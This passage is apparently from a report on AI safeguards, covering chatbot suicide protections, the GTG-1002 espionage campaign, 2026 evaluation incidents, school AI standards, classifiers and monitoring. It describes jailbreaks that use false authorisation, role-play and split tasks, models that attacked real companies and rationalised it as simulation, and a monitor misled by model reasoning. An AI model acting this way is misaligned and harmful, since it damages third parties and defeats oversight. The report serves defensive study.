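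Thubron reports that OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed its restrictions on mental health topics a month afterwards. Taken literally, the ban would also end the fiction exception for under-18s, if OpenAI knows their age. A 16-year-old using an adult's account could still get the adult version. Neither the announcement nor the ban shows how well the new protections work. Measuring that would require tests of long conversations in which a user changes the stated purpose.

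### Limits on a chatbot as protection

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in crisis to hotlines, such as 988 in the United States, but acknowledges that some safeguards might not activate in longer conversations. This is a serious weakness, because a person who relies on a chatbot for support may talk to it for months. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from their usual assistant character when users disclose emotional distress. This suggests one possible cause, though they studied smaller open models, not ChatGPT.

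A chatbot can't be sure who is in danger. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a person at risk, and that a classifier catches 95% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Only about 9% of the flagged conversations would involve someone at risk.

The best response to a single flag is therefore one that does little harm if the flag is wrong. A kind question and a crisis line number might mildly annoy a novelist, but a police visit could be traumatic. Repeated flags should count for more, though not as much as they would if they were independent. A second independent flag would raise the probability of danger in this example from about 9% to about 90%, but a novelist working on a chapter about suicide could set off the classifier every day. Still, 377 flagged messages from one teenager would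 be a strong reason to have a trained person look at the conversation.

The Raines want the court to go further. Their demands include age checks for every user, independent audits and the automatic end of any conversation that mentions suicide or self-harm, according to *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* in Law Commentary. Ending the conversation would stop the chatbot from giving dangerous information, and users could not get around the rule by claiming a fictional or academic purpose, as long as the software recognised the subject. But it would also cut off people who had just disclosed something they might not have told anyone else, as well as bereaved relatives and trainee counsellors who need to practise with simulated clients.

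A less drastic rule would keep the conversation open but permanently withhold methods after a user says they intend to self-harm. The chatbot could still listen, encourage the person to contact someone they trust and give details of local help. Withholding methods can be useful even if the information exists elsewhere. Schoene and Canca point out that distraction and delay can interrupt an impulse before someone acts on it, and that research databases don't organise information for an individual the way a chatbot does.

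The test suggested for history lessons also works reasonably well for users who have disclosed nothing. A student writing an essay about suicide prevention may need to know about risk factors, warning signs and the evidence that restricting access to dangerous means saves lives, but the essay doesn't need a comparison of methods. If the chatbot withholds such comparisons from everyone, it doesn't have to work out whether a particular user is really a student.

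Some professionals need more information, such as a doctor treating an overdose. Schoene and Canca suggest verified accounts that give different groups access to different functions. This would help a hospital, which already knows who its staff are, more than a public chatbot that anyone can use without proving who they are. It also wouldn't protect a doctor who is personally at risk, so a statement of intent should still override the user's credentials.

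Even a chatbot that withholds every method can't check on someone after the conversation ends. It may give a crisis line number without confirmation that the person called, and it can't sit with them while they wait for help. OpenAI's proposed network of professionals would address part of this problem, but only if enough trained people were available when the chatbot made a referral.

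## Security work presented as an authorised test

Companies hire security consultants to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. This work, known as penetration testing, depends on permission. The client normally signs an agreement listing the systems the consultants may attack, and attacking anything else can be a crime.

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot to help her look for weak passwords on a hospital's booking system. This is ordinary work if the hospital has hired her to test the system, but otherwise she is asking for help with a break-in. Her message could be identical in both cases, and the chatbot can't see whether she has a contract. Even a genuine contract wouldn't authorise the test if it covered the hospital's website but not the booking system.

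A chatbot can leave the working details out of a history lesson or an essay about suicide prevention, but a security tester needs methods that work. Refusing all requests for these methods would make the chatbot useless to the people who defend hospital systems, while accepting every claim of permission would help anyone willing to lie about having it.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its tool for letting a model write and run software. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and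 broke into a handful of them.

Claude's safety training should have made it refuse, and Anthropic describes role-play as the key to getting past that training. According to Anthropic's full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. According to a shorter announcement, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Taxonomies of scenario framing distinguish claims about the user from personas given to the model, but the operators may have used both. They lied about having permission in either case, and nothing in either account suggests that they told Claude the targets were imaginary.

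They also built software that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as checking a system for weaknesses or testing a password, and handed these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Real penetration testing consists of similar jobs, so they seemed routine for someone in the claimed profession and gave Claude little reason to doubt the claim. The tools wouldn't have raised suspicion either, because the group mostly used the same freely available software as real testers.

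This division of work also weakens a safeguard that makes sense for classrooms, tracking the whole conversation, because an attack spread over many sessions may not be visible in any one of them. But some of the later jobs are harder to describe as innocent. For example, Claude sorted stolen records by their intelligence value, which a penetration tester would rarely need to do.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People made the most important decisions, stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

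Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect them earlier.

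### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic published very little that outsiders could use to confirm this account. The report names no victims and contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or code samples, that other defenders could compare with their own records. It also doesn't explain the evidence for blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic says it shared information with industry partners and the authorities, so some people outside the company may be able to check more.

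The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the request rate in its announcement from thousands per second to several per second. The correction matters a little because the company uses the speed of the attack as evidence that Claude was working autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for someone typing, which proves that software was sending the requests but not how many of the choices were Claude's.

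Anthropic also has an interest in the story. It sells AI for defending networks, and in the report it urges security teams to use AI for defence. But it also admits that spies used its own product against governments and businesses, which is bad publicity. The basic account is probably right, but the exact percentage is less certain.

The evidence that role-play made Claude comply is weaker than the evidence that the campaign happened. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude refused the same jobs when nobody claimed to be a tester, so the effect of that false claim can't be separated from the effect of splitting the work into smaller jobs. Some of the smaller jobs may have needed no cover story.

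### Exercises that reached real companies

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during security tests, although no user had lied to the models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, the second by a major laboratory that month, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

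Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

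The developer therefore set this frame in good faith. The models had safety training but ran without the classifiers that protect released products, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, one of which involved four runs against the same company. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

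| Model | What it took its targets to be | Signs that they were real or unrelated | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A live public website with records of 433 users | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Genuine security certificates, checks against automated sign-ups, and other organisations' systems running its code | Explained the signs away and continued |
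| Internal research model | Other competitors' practice machines inside a copy of the internet | Genuine certificates, and later a real company's name | Stopped, after breaking into one system |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Servers that seemed unconnected with its task | Continued until it used up its budget |

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded users' details and deleted at least one account.

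Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, where 15 outside systems ran it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the code on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It also treated the computers' date of 2026, which was correct, as proof that the environment was staged.

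The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target, recognised that it could no longer reach the target, and used a command to abandon the task. A fault in the test software stopped the command from working. The model tried the command seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into a machine that belonged to someone else.

### How much a mistaken belief explains

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and its developer's intentions). By its account, the models attacked real systems mainly because they thought the systems were part of the exercise.

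In September, Anthropic revised this explanation after further experiments. It now identifies two faults in the models themselves: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm. The company also concedes that it shouldn't have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of information from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said at about 1% of its steps that the systems were real.

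The researchers then returned to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the code, strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the new evidence. If the model had acted this way because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief so much should have made some difference.

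Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the code by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it still looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model seems to have needed near-certainty that it was attacking someone real before it would stop, when reasonable doubt about whether the target was simulated should have been enough. In one exchange, the researchers asked it to estimate the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was carrying on, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%.

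Belief in the simulation explains more of the internal research model's behaviour. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was simulated. The model backed off every time the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the environment was real, but never when they inserted one that it was simulated.

In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that this model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised a real company. The later experiments suggest that this was luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs when the researchers replayed the moment. But when they told the model it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

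Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and it answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. Although nobody had told it so, it had apparently assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

The researchers tested this by changing what the model saw when it found the company:

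| Information added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's behaviour barely changed with more evidence that the company was real, but it changed a lot with evidence that the model lacked permission. With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data rather than trying to break in. When asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that nobody had.

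Mistaking the environment for a simulation therefore explains only part of what happened. It explains much of the research model's conduct and less of Mythos 5's. It doesn't explain the conduct of Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real, or of the early Opus 4.6, whose reasoning never described the environment as simulated. Both Opus models assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise.

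Momentum probably explains some of the rest. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it could interact only with systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Qwen's broker persona faded after a run of ordinary questions, whereas Mythos 5 kept generating more steps of the same attack.

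Training may also have contributed. Developers train models in many simulated environments, where a model that assumes nothing is real will usually be right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as using a colleague's payment card, on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Anthropic found no single cause, but it now regrets leaving out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. A version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning.

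The Next Web puts more weight on the testing arrangements, because the same partner built all four exercises. The arrangements explain how the models reached the internet, and closing the connection would have prevented the harm, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 continued after writing that the target might be real.

Newer models seem better. In 150 runs of a new exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. This limits what the results show, because researchers can't safely test models on real victims. A model that recognises every simulation could look reckless in tests and still behave well outside them, but it could also make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

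Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, and other models graded many of the replies. The experiments began partway through an attack, which may have encouraged the models to continue it. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which will have access to Anthropic's staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks.

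### Different lies need different checks

The spies behind GTG-1002 falsely claimed, in effect, that the owners of real systems had agreed to an attack. In Anthropic's exercises, the prompt included a false statement that there was no outside system to attack. Damianakis and Psounis also separate claims of authority from claims of unreality, treating the first as a change to the model's reason for complying and the second as a change to its situation.

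The target's owner can confirm whether a security test is authorised. If Nadia says that a hospital has hired her, the company providing the chatbot could ask the hospital to confirm the agreement and list the systems it covers. Checking Nadia's identity would help less, since a qualified consultant can still attack an organisation that never hired her. In the GTG-1002 case, asking the target organisations would have exposed the lie the operators told Claude.

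Whoever controls the network should check any claim that a security exercise is simulated. Before the exercise starts, engineers can test whether its machines can reach outside systems and block every connection that the exercise doesn't need. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck similarly argued that a model's judgement can't serve as containment and that the infrastructure has to enforce authorisation.

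Neither check can replace the other. A sealed network would be useless for Nadia's test because she has to reach the hospital's real systems, and you couldn't tell from the hospital's permission whether a practice network had an open connection. The Opus 4.7 case shows why an exercise should also state its limits. The developer had said the setting wasn't real, but once the model found a real company, it needed to know whether it had permission. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope.

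Checks also must not rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Likewise, the programming tutor's judge model never receives the student's message.

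A general exemption for exercises can cause the same problem. Claude Code's automatic mode, which checks each action before the model takes it, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the checker had instructions to allow.

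## Safeguards and the standards that require them

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets standards for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges in England. Under these standards, products should "offer robust protection against 'jailbreaking' by users trying to access prohibited material". The department first published the document in January 2025 as "expectations". It renamed them "standards" on 19 January 2026, according to the change log govdiff (2026), and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

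### What the standards ask of a chatbot

Several of the other requirements also affect role-play. Filtering has to work throughout a conversation, take context into account, and handle misspellings and other languages. Suppliers should test their products with a realistic range of users, and test every new version or model before releasing it. If pupils use the product, it has to record their prompts and its replies, and alert a supervisor at the school when someone tries to get harmful content. The pupil should see a notice that explains the block in language suited to their age.

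The section on cognitive development covers ordinary homework. By default, a product shouldn't provide final answers or complete worked examples. It should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. *SHAPE*'s rule depends instead on what the pupil has mastered, so a pupil who tries hard without success could see the solution under the English standards but not under *SHAPE*. The department doesn't define "prohibited material", so it is unclear whether the clause on jailbreaking also protects homework answers.

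The department doesn't want products to seem like people, so it tells suppliers to avoid names, avatars and phrases such as "I think". It makes an exception for role-play that has a time limit and a teaching purpose, if the product clearly marks where the role-play begins and ends. A chatbot that teaches French could therefore play a waiter for ten minutes, but a permanent study companion with a name and a face would break the rule. The department is concerned here about emotional attachment, but a time limit could also help against jailbreaks by giving the software a fixed moment to drop the character.

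The section on manipulation has no such exception. It prohibits products from deceiving users, pressuring them, or using fear or guilt to motivate them. A simulated fraudster in a lesson about scams would do all of these. The department presumably doesn't mean to ban that lesson, since the pupil knows about the deception, but a cautious supplier might leave the fraudster out.

The department seems to know that the standards need interpreting. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the university and the department asked the public to invent examples of products that meet the standards, products that fail them, and edge cases. They planned to publish a selection in November 2026.

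### Who has to comply, and how a school can tell

The standards are guidance, although officials sometimes describe them in stronger terms. A parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* says developers "must meet" them, and the Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) tells school staff to always follow them. Some laws the standards refer to, such as data protection law and the Online Safety Act, are binding on suppliers. The standards cover only products for schools and colleges in England, so they do not apply to a hospital's simulated patient or a company's sales trainer.

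The supplier that deals with the school is responsible even for standards that only the developer of the underlying model can meet. For example, a small tutoring company that rents a model from OpenAI has to assure the school that the model resists jailbreaks, although the company had no part in training it.

The department sets no figure for "robust". The original version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), explained that it focused on outcomes and left the methods to suppliers. That is reasonable, because a rule written in 2023 might have required little more than a filter for DAN prompts. But a standard based on outcomes needs a way to measure them. GPT-5 withheld answers from 74% of unprepared students under *SHAPE*'s role-play prompt, and without a set figure, a supplier could decide for itself whether that counts as robust.

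For now, suppliers mostly assess their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which reports that more than 380,000 educators use its platform, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials, makes its claim in the title of Urquhart's article, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. Both claims may be true, but the EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that certification and procurement in this field rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, with little independent checking of how products behave.

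The government now proposes a certification scheme, which the Department for Education would run in-house and might make a legal requirement if too few companies join (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). The consultation opened on 10 November 2026 and covers AI tutoring tools (Tes, 2026, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*).

Schools would learn much more about jailbreaks from the scheme if its assessors ran attacks themselves. But if an assessor tries only 20 disguised requests and none succeeds, the true success rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 attempts without a success to bring that limit down to 1%.

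Even a careful operator can't promise complete protection. In *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024), the British Government Digital Service (GDS) described working with security specialists and monitoring its public chatbot, but acknowledged that users might still jailbreak it.

### Whether the EU's AI Act would apply

The European Union's AI Act sets binding robustness rules only for systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. Evaluation counts even if its purpose is to steer a student's learning. A maths tutoring chatbot that assesses pupils and chooses their next exercise would probably be high-risk, while a chatbot that only plays a waiter probably wouldn't.

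Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use or outputs by exploiting weaknesses. A stranger who plants instructions in a worksheet clearly fits that description, but a pupil may not, because the school has authorised the pupil to use the tutor. The article also requires systems to cope with errors and faults that arise from their interaction with people, which might cover role-play that nobody intended as an attack.

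These duties will apply to educational systems from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Rules for characters and fiction

Suppose a class is studying *Romeo and Juliet*. Priya asks the school's chatbot to play the apothecary who sells Romeo his poison so she can practise the scene. Callum asks for the same character in the same shop, but wants the apothecary to explain how to make a poison that would work today. The two requests share a role, a setting and much of their vocabulary, so a safeguard that checks only the role-play frame will treat them alike.

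A model maker's first safeguard is a written set of rules for its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. Since September 2025, the Spec has ranked instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. "Developer" here means the company building on the model, in this case the school's supplier. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. If the recipe Callum requests is dangerous enough, those rules prohibit it, whichever character delivers it.

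The ranking of instructions also applies to homework help. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version, gives the example of a maths tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old. The tutor's instructions are not to give away the answer, and they take precedence over the student's request for a full solution.

According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec also allowed a model to transform hazardous information that a user supplied, for example by translating it, but restricted the model from producing such information itself. The exception makes sense because a translation adds little to what the user already knows. It wouldn't apply to Callum, because he has no recipe for the model to translate.

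In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* introduced rules for users aged 13 to 17. The model should refuse to take part in immersive role-play with them that involves self-harm, sexual content or violence. The scene in *Romeo and Juliet* where Romeo buys poison to kill himself comes close to that. If the model applied the rule too broadly, a student couldn't use it to rehearse a play commonly taught in schools.

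Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It compares Claude to an actor who plays different parts but keeps the same values, and tells the model to resist attempts to undermine those values through role-play or hypotheticals. It doesn't count statements made within a role-play as lies, so the apothecary can claim to own a shop. Some protections for users apply whatever the operator's instructions. For instance, Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A chatbot playing a patient would therefore have to break character if a trainee described a real emergency of this kind.

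Both companies' documents describe how models should behave, but in *SHAPE*, a test much like OpenAI's maths-tutor example, role play often got models to break the operator's rule.

An operator can add rules to the system prompt. Specific rules probably help, since Park and colleagues' list of educational risks protected models better than a general teaching role did. For the apothecary, the school could allow any character in a set text but forbid every character to give ingredients, doses or methods of preparation. This rule belongs near the start of the prompt, where it seems to have more effect. It is easy to add and change, but a determined pupil will still get past it sometimes.

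### Training on the harm of the answer

Safety training used to mainly teach models to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. Disguising a request works well against this training because it changes the request the model has to judge. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI described how the company instead trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it could without producing a harmful answer, whatever the request looked like.

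During training, each answer receives a score for helpfulness, h, and a score for safety, s. The model's reward is roughly their product:

reward = h × s

If Callum's apothecary gives him a working recipe, the answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A flat refusal to play the scene might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If the apothecary haggles, worries about the death penalty for selling poison and never describes how he makes it, the answer might score 1 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.8. This answer has the highest reward and also suits Priya, so the model doesn't have to work out which pupil is honest.

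Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions, with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. Because the two differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed mainly in training method. In both comparisons, safe-completion training made models more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe. Safety improved most for requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose. OpenAI tested its own method, but the matched pair makes the result fairly convincing. In September 2025, the company updated its Model Spec to match, replacing the guidance on refusals with guidance on safe completions.

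Later results suggest that the method didn't fully stop disguised requests from getting unsafe replies. OpenAI had adopted the method before it released GPT-5.1, yet Said and Sani found that phrasing requests in the past tense still made unsafe replies from that model much more likely. If the model had judged only the harm in its answers, the tense should have made little difference. Many of the offences they tested were fairly minor, so this is weaker evidence about requests involving poisons or weapons.

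The method also works only when the answer itself is harmful, so it does little to protect a maths tutor. Checking the student's mastery outside the model is more promising in that case.

An operator that rents a model can't retrain it but can choose which one to use. The school could ask for Callum's scene in many wordings and compare how often each candidate model gives usable instructions. It should also check how often each model refuses Priya.

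### Classifiers on prompts and replies

If the model makes a mistake, a classifier can still stop the reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. This "constitution" is a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, separate from the constitution that guides Claude's character. The researchers had a language model write many examples of each kind, then translate them and reword them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on prompts and another on replies. The reply classifier checks each reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

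This design helps against role-play because the researchers can generate training examples in which a fictional character gives dangerous instructions, and harmless examples in which a character only talks about a dangerous subject. The classifier can then learn to respond to the instructions rather than the character.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions. Nobody found one, but this version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, which also made it easier to protect.

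The researchers then built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 attacks written by a model. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic put a version online for a week in February 2025 and invited people to get through eight levels. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

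It examined prompts and replies separately, which left it vulnerable to attackers who split a request into harmless-looking pieces or had the model use innocent names for dangerous things. Either trick suits role-play, where a character might plausibly speak in code. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. If Callum has agreed with the apothecary that "rosemary" will stand for something else, this classifier might detect the substitution.

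Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in stages. A lightweight check of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. This first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a closer look. Anthropic reports that the system uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run its full classifier on everything, and that it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

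In a school where pupils send 20,000 harmless messages a day, a false refusal rate of 0.38% means 76 wrongful refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05% means 10. Anthropic measured these rates on its general traffic, and a chemistry class probably asks more questions that sound alarming than the average user does, so the real numbers could be higher.

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They might not flag a simple household poison, and they are not designed to flag an essay or a solved equation. General classifiers have the same limitation, as Park and colleagues found with Qwen3Guard. An operator could use Anthropic's method with its own lists of permitted and prohibited content. For *Romeo and Juliet*, the permitted list could include characters selling and fearing poison, and the prohibited list would cover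 ingredients, doses and preparation.

Classifiers are still the most practical safeguard of this kind for a supplier that rents its model because, unlike activation capping, they don't require access to the model's internals.

### Monitoring the whole conversation

Callum might ask the apothecary what he keeps on the top shelf, then how much he uses, then how long he heats it. None of these questions reveals much by itself. A monitor that reads only the latest exchange could miss the pattern, which is presumably why the English standards require filtering throughout a conversation.

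A monitor can keep a short record as the conversation develops, which needs to include the current role, who set it, and any sensitive details the chatbot has already given. Before each reply, ordinary code or another model checks whether the new details would complete a method. Priya can rehearse for as long as she likes without adding sensitive details to the record, while Callum's conversation keeps adding them until the chatbot, playing the apothecary, eventually has to change the subject.

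The record should also keep any sign that a pupil is in danger. If Priya had said before the rehearsal that she wanted to die, the same scene would need a completely different response. A check of the final reply alone might find nothing wrong, because the apothecary has given no method, but her earlier message makes the scene unsafe for her. The department expects products to detect distress, direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the school's safeguarding lead. OpenAI's release notes describe a related measure from autumn 2025, in which ChatGPT passed conversations with signs of acute distress to models that handled them better.

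Park and colleagues' attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could adapt over several messages, which is good evidence that conversations need monitoring. There is much less evidence that monitoring works in schools. Charles and colleagues did not test the classroom monitor they proposed, and the standards do not refer to any trial.

False alarms add up over a conversation, just as repeated attempts at a jailbreak do. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a pupil who sends 40 messages in a lesson has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. In a class of 30, about ten pupils would trigger one. A safeguarding lead who received ten false alarms a lesson would soon stop reading alerts carefully.

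A lesson on *Romeo and Juliet* could be worse, because the monitor's errors wouldn't be independent. The department lists mentions of suicide among the signs of distress that a product should detect, and both title characters kill themselves, so a crude monitor could flag the entire class. The standards also call for moderation that takes context into account, so the supplier could tell the monitor which text the class is reading. But a monitor that treated the play as a blanket exemption would repeat the mistake of the checker that approved Claude's attacks because they resembled an exercise.

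### Checking who is asking

Some people need details that a chatbot withholds from everyone else. Verified access lets the chatbot's operator give them more once it has checked their claims. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes an example from security work. Since August 2026, its Daybreak programme has had two tiers for approved defenders, Blue and Red, and OpenAI recommends Blue for most defensive work. The tiers are for "explicitly authorized engagements", a condition that covers permission as well as identity, but OpenAI would still have to confirm each engagement with the system's owner.

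Schools have an easier job because they already know who their staff and pupils are. The English standards require products to let administrators set different permissions for different users. The software can take a user's status from the login and ignore any claims about it in messages. If Callum then said he was a chemistry teacher, it would not change what the chatbot is allowed to tell him. This would also deal with the part of *SHAPE*'s role-play prompt where the user claimed to be a maths teacher.

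The standards apply the same idea to homework. A product should require a teacher's approval, or at least put some obstacle in the way, before a pupil can switch from coaching to full solutions. The approval should change a setting outside the conversation, so that a pupil can't unlock solutions just by telling the chatbot that a teacher agreed.

Verified access can't be used to distinguish Priya from Callum, since both have ordinary pupil accounts. A request from a teacher's account isn't necessarily safe either, because pupils find passwords and teachers can be at risk themselves. The amount of access should depend on the task, since neither an English teacher nor her class needs a poison recipe.

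When a chatbot can take actions as well as talk, limiting what it can do is often more reliable than checking the user. Utah's prescribing pilot, for example, excludes controlled drugs.

### What the safeguards cost

A supplier could meet much of the English standard on filtering with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything unpleasant. The department asks for products that perform as intended and take context into account, but it sets no limit on wrongful refusals and doesn't ask suppliers to report them. Lucas reports that the proposed certification will focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and if it measures nothing else, it will favour the products that refuse the most.

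History courses would be among the first to suffer, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion's retraining stopped every past-tense attack but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. In drama courses, a model that stops whenever a character threatens someone can't be used to rehearse most tragedies. Health courses are harder because they have to teach some facts that a person in crisis could use to harm themselves. A college student training as a care worker, for example, has to learn which doses of common painkillers are dangerous. The college could allow such questions from accounts on the course while keeping the distress monitor on, and accept that a few students will get a kind message they didn't need.

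Assessors could measure how often a safeguard blocks honest users by pairing every disguised request with an honest one that uses the same role-play or simulation frame. A product that blocks 95% of disguised requests and 2% of honest ones is clearly better than one that blocks 99% and 40%, although the second would score higher on a test that counted only disguised requests.

Monitoring reduces pupils' privacy. The standards call for a log of every prompt and reply, and for reports on how long each pupil uses the product, how often they ask it to do their thinking, and how much they engage with it emotionally. The reports on emotional engagement shouldn't directly disclose what the pupil typed, and suppliers should keep only the minimum data and restrict who sees it. These limits are sensible but hard to reconcile with a full log. Lucas also notes that the certification plan followed a report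 by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, that found recurring compliance gaps among ed tech companies. Some of the same companies would hold the logs.

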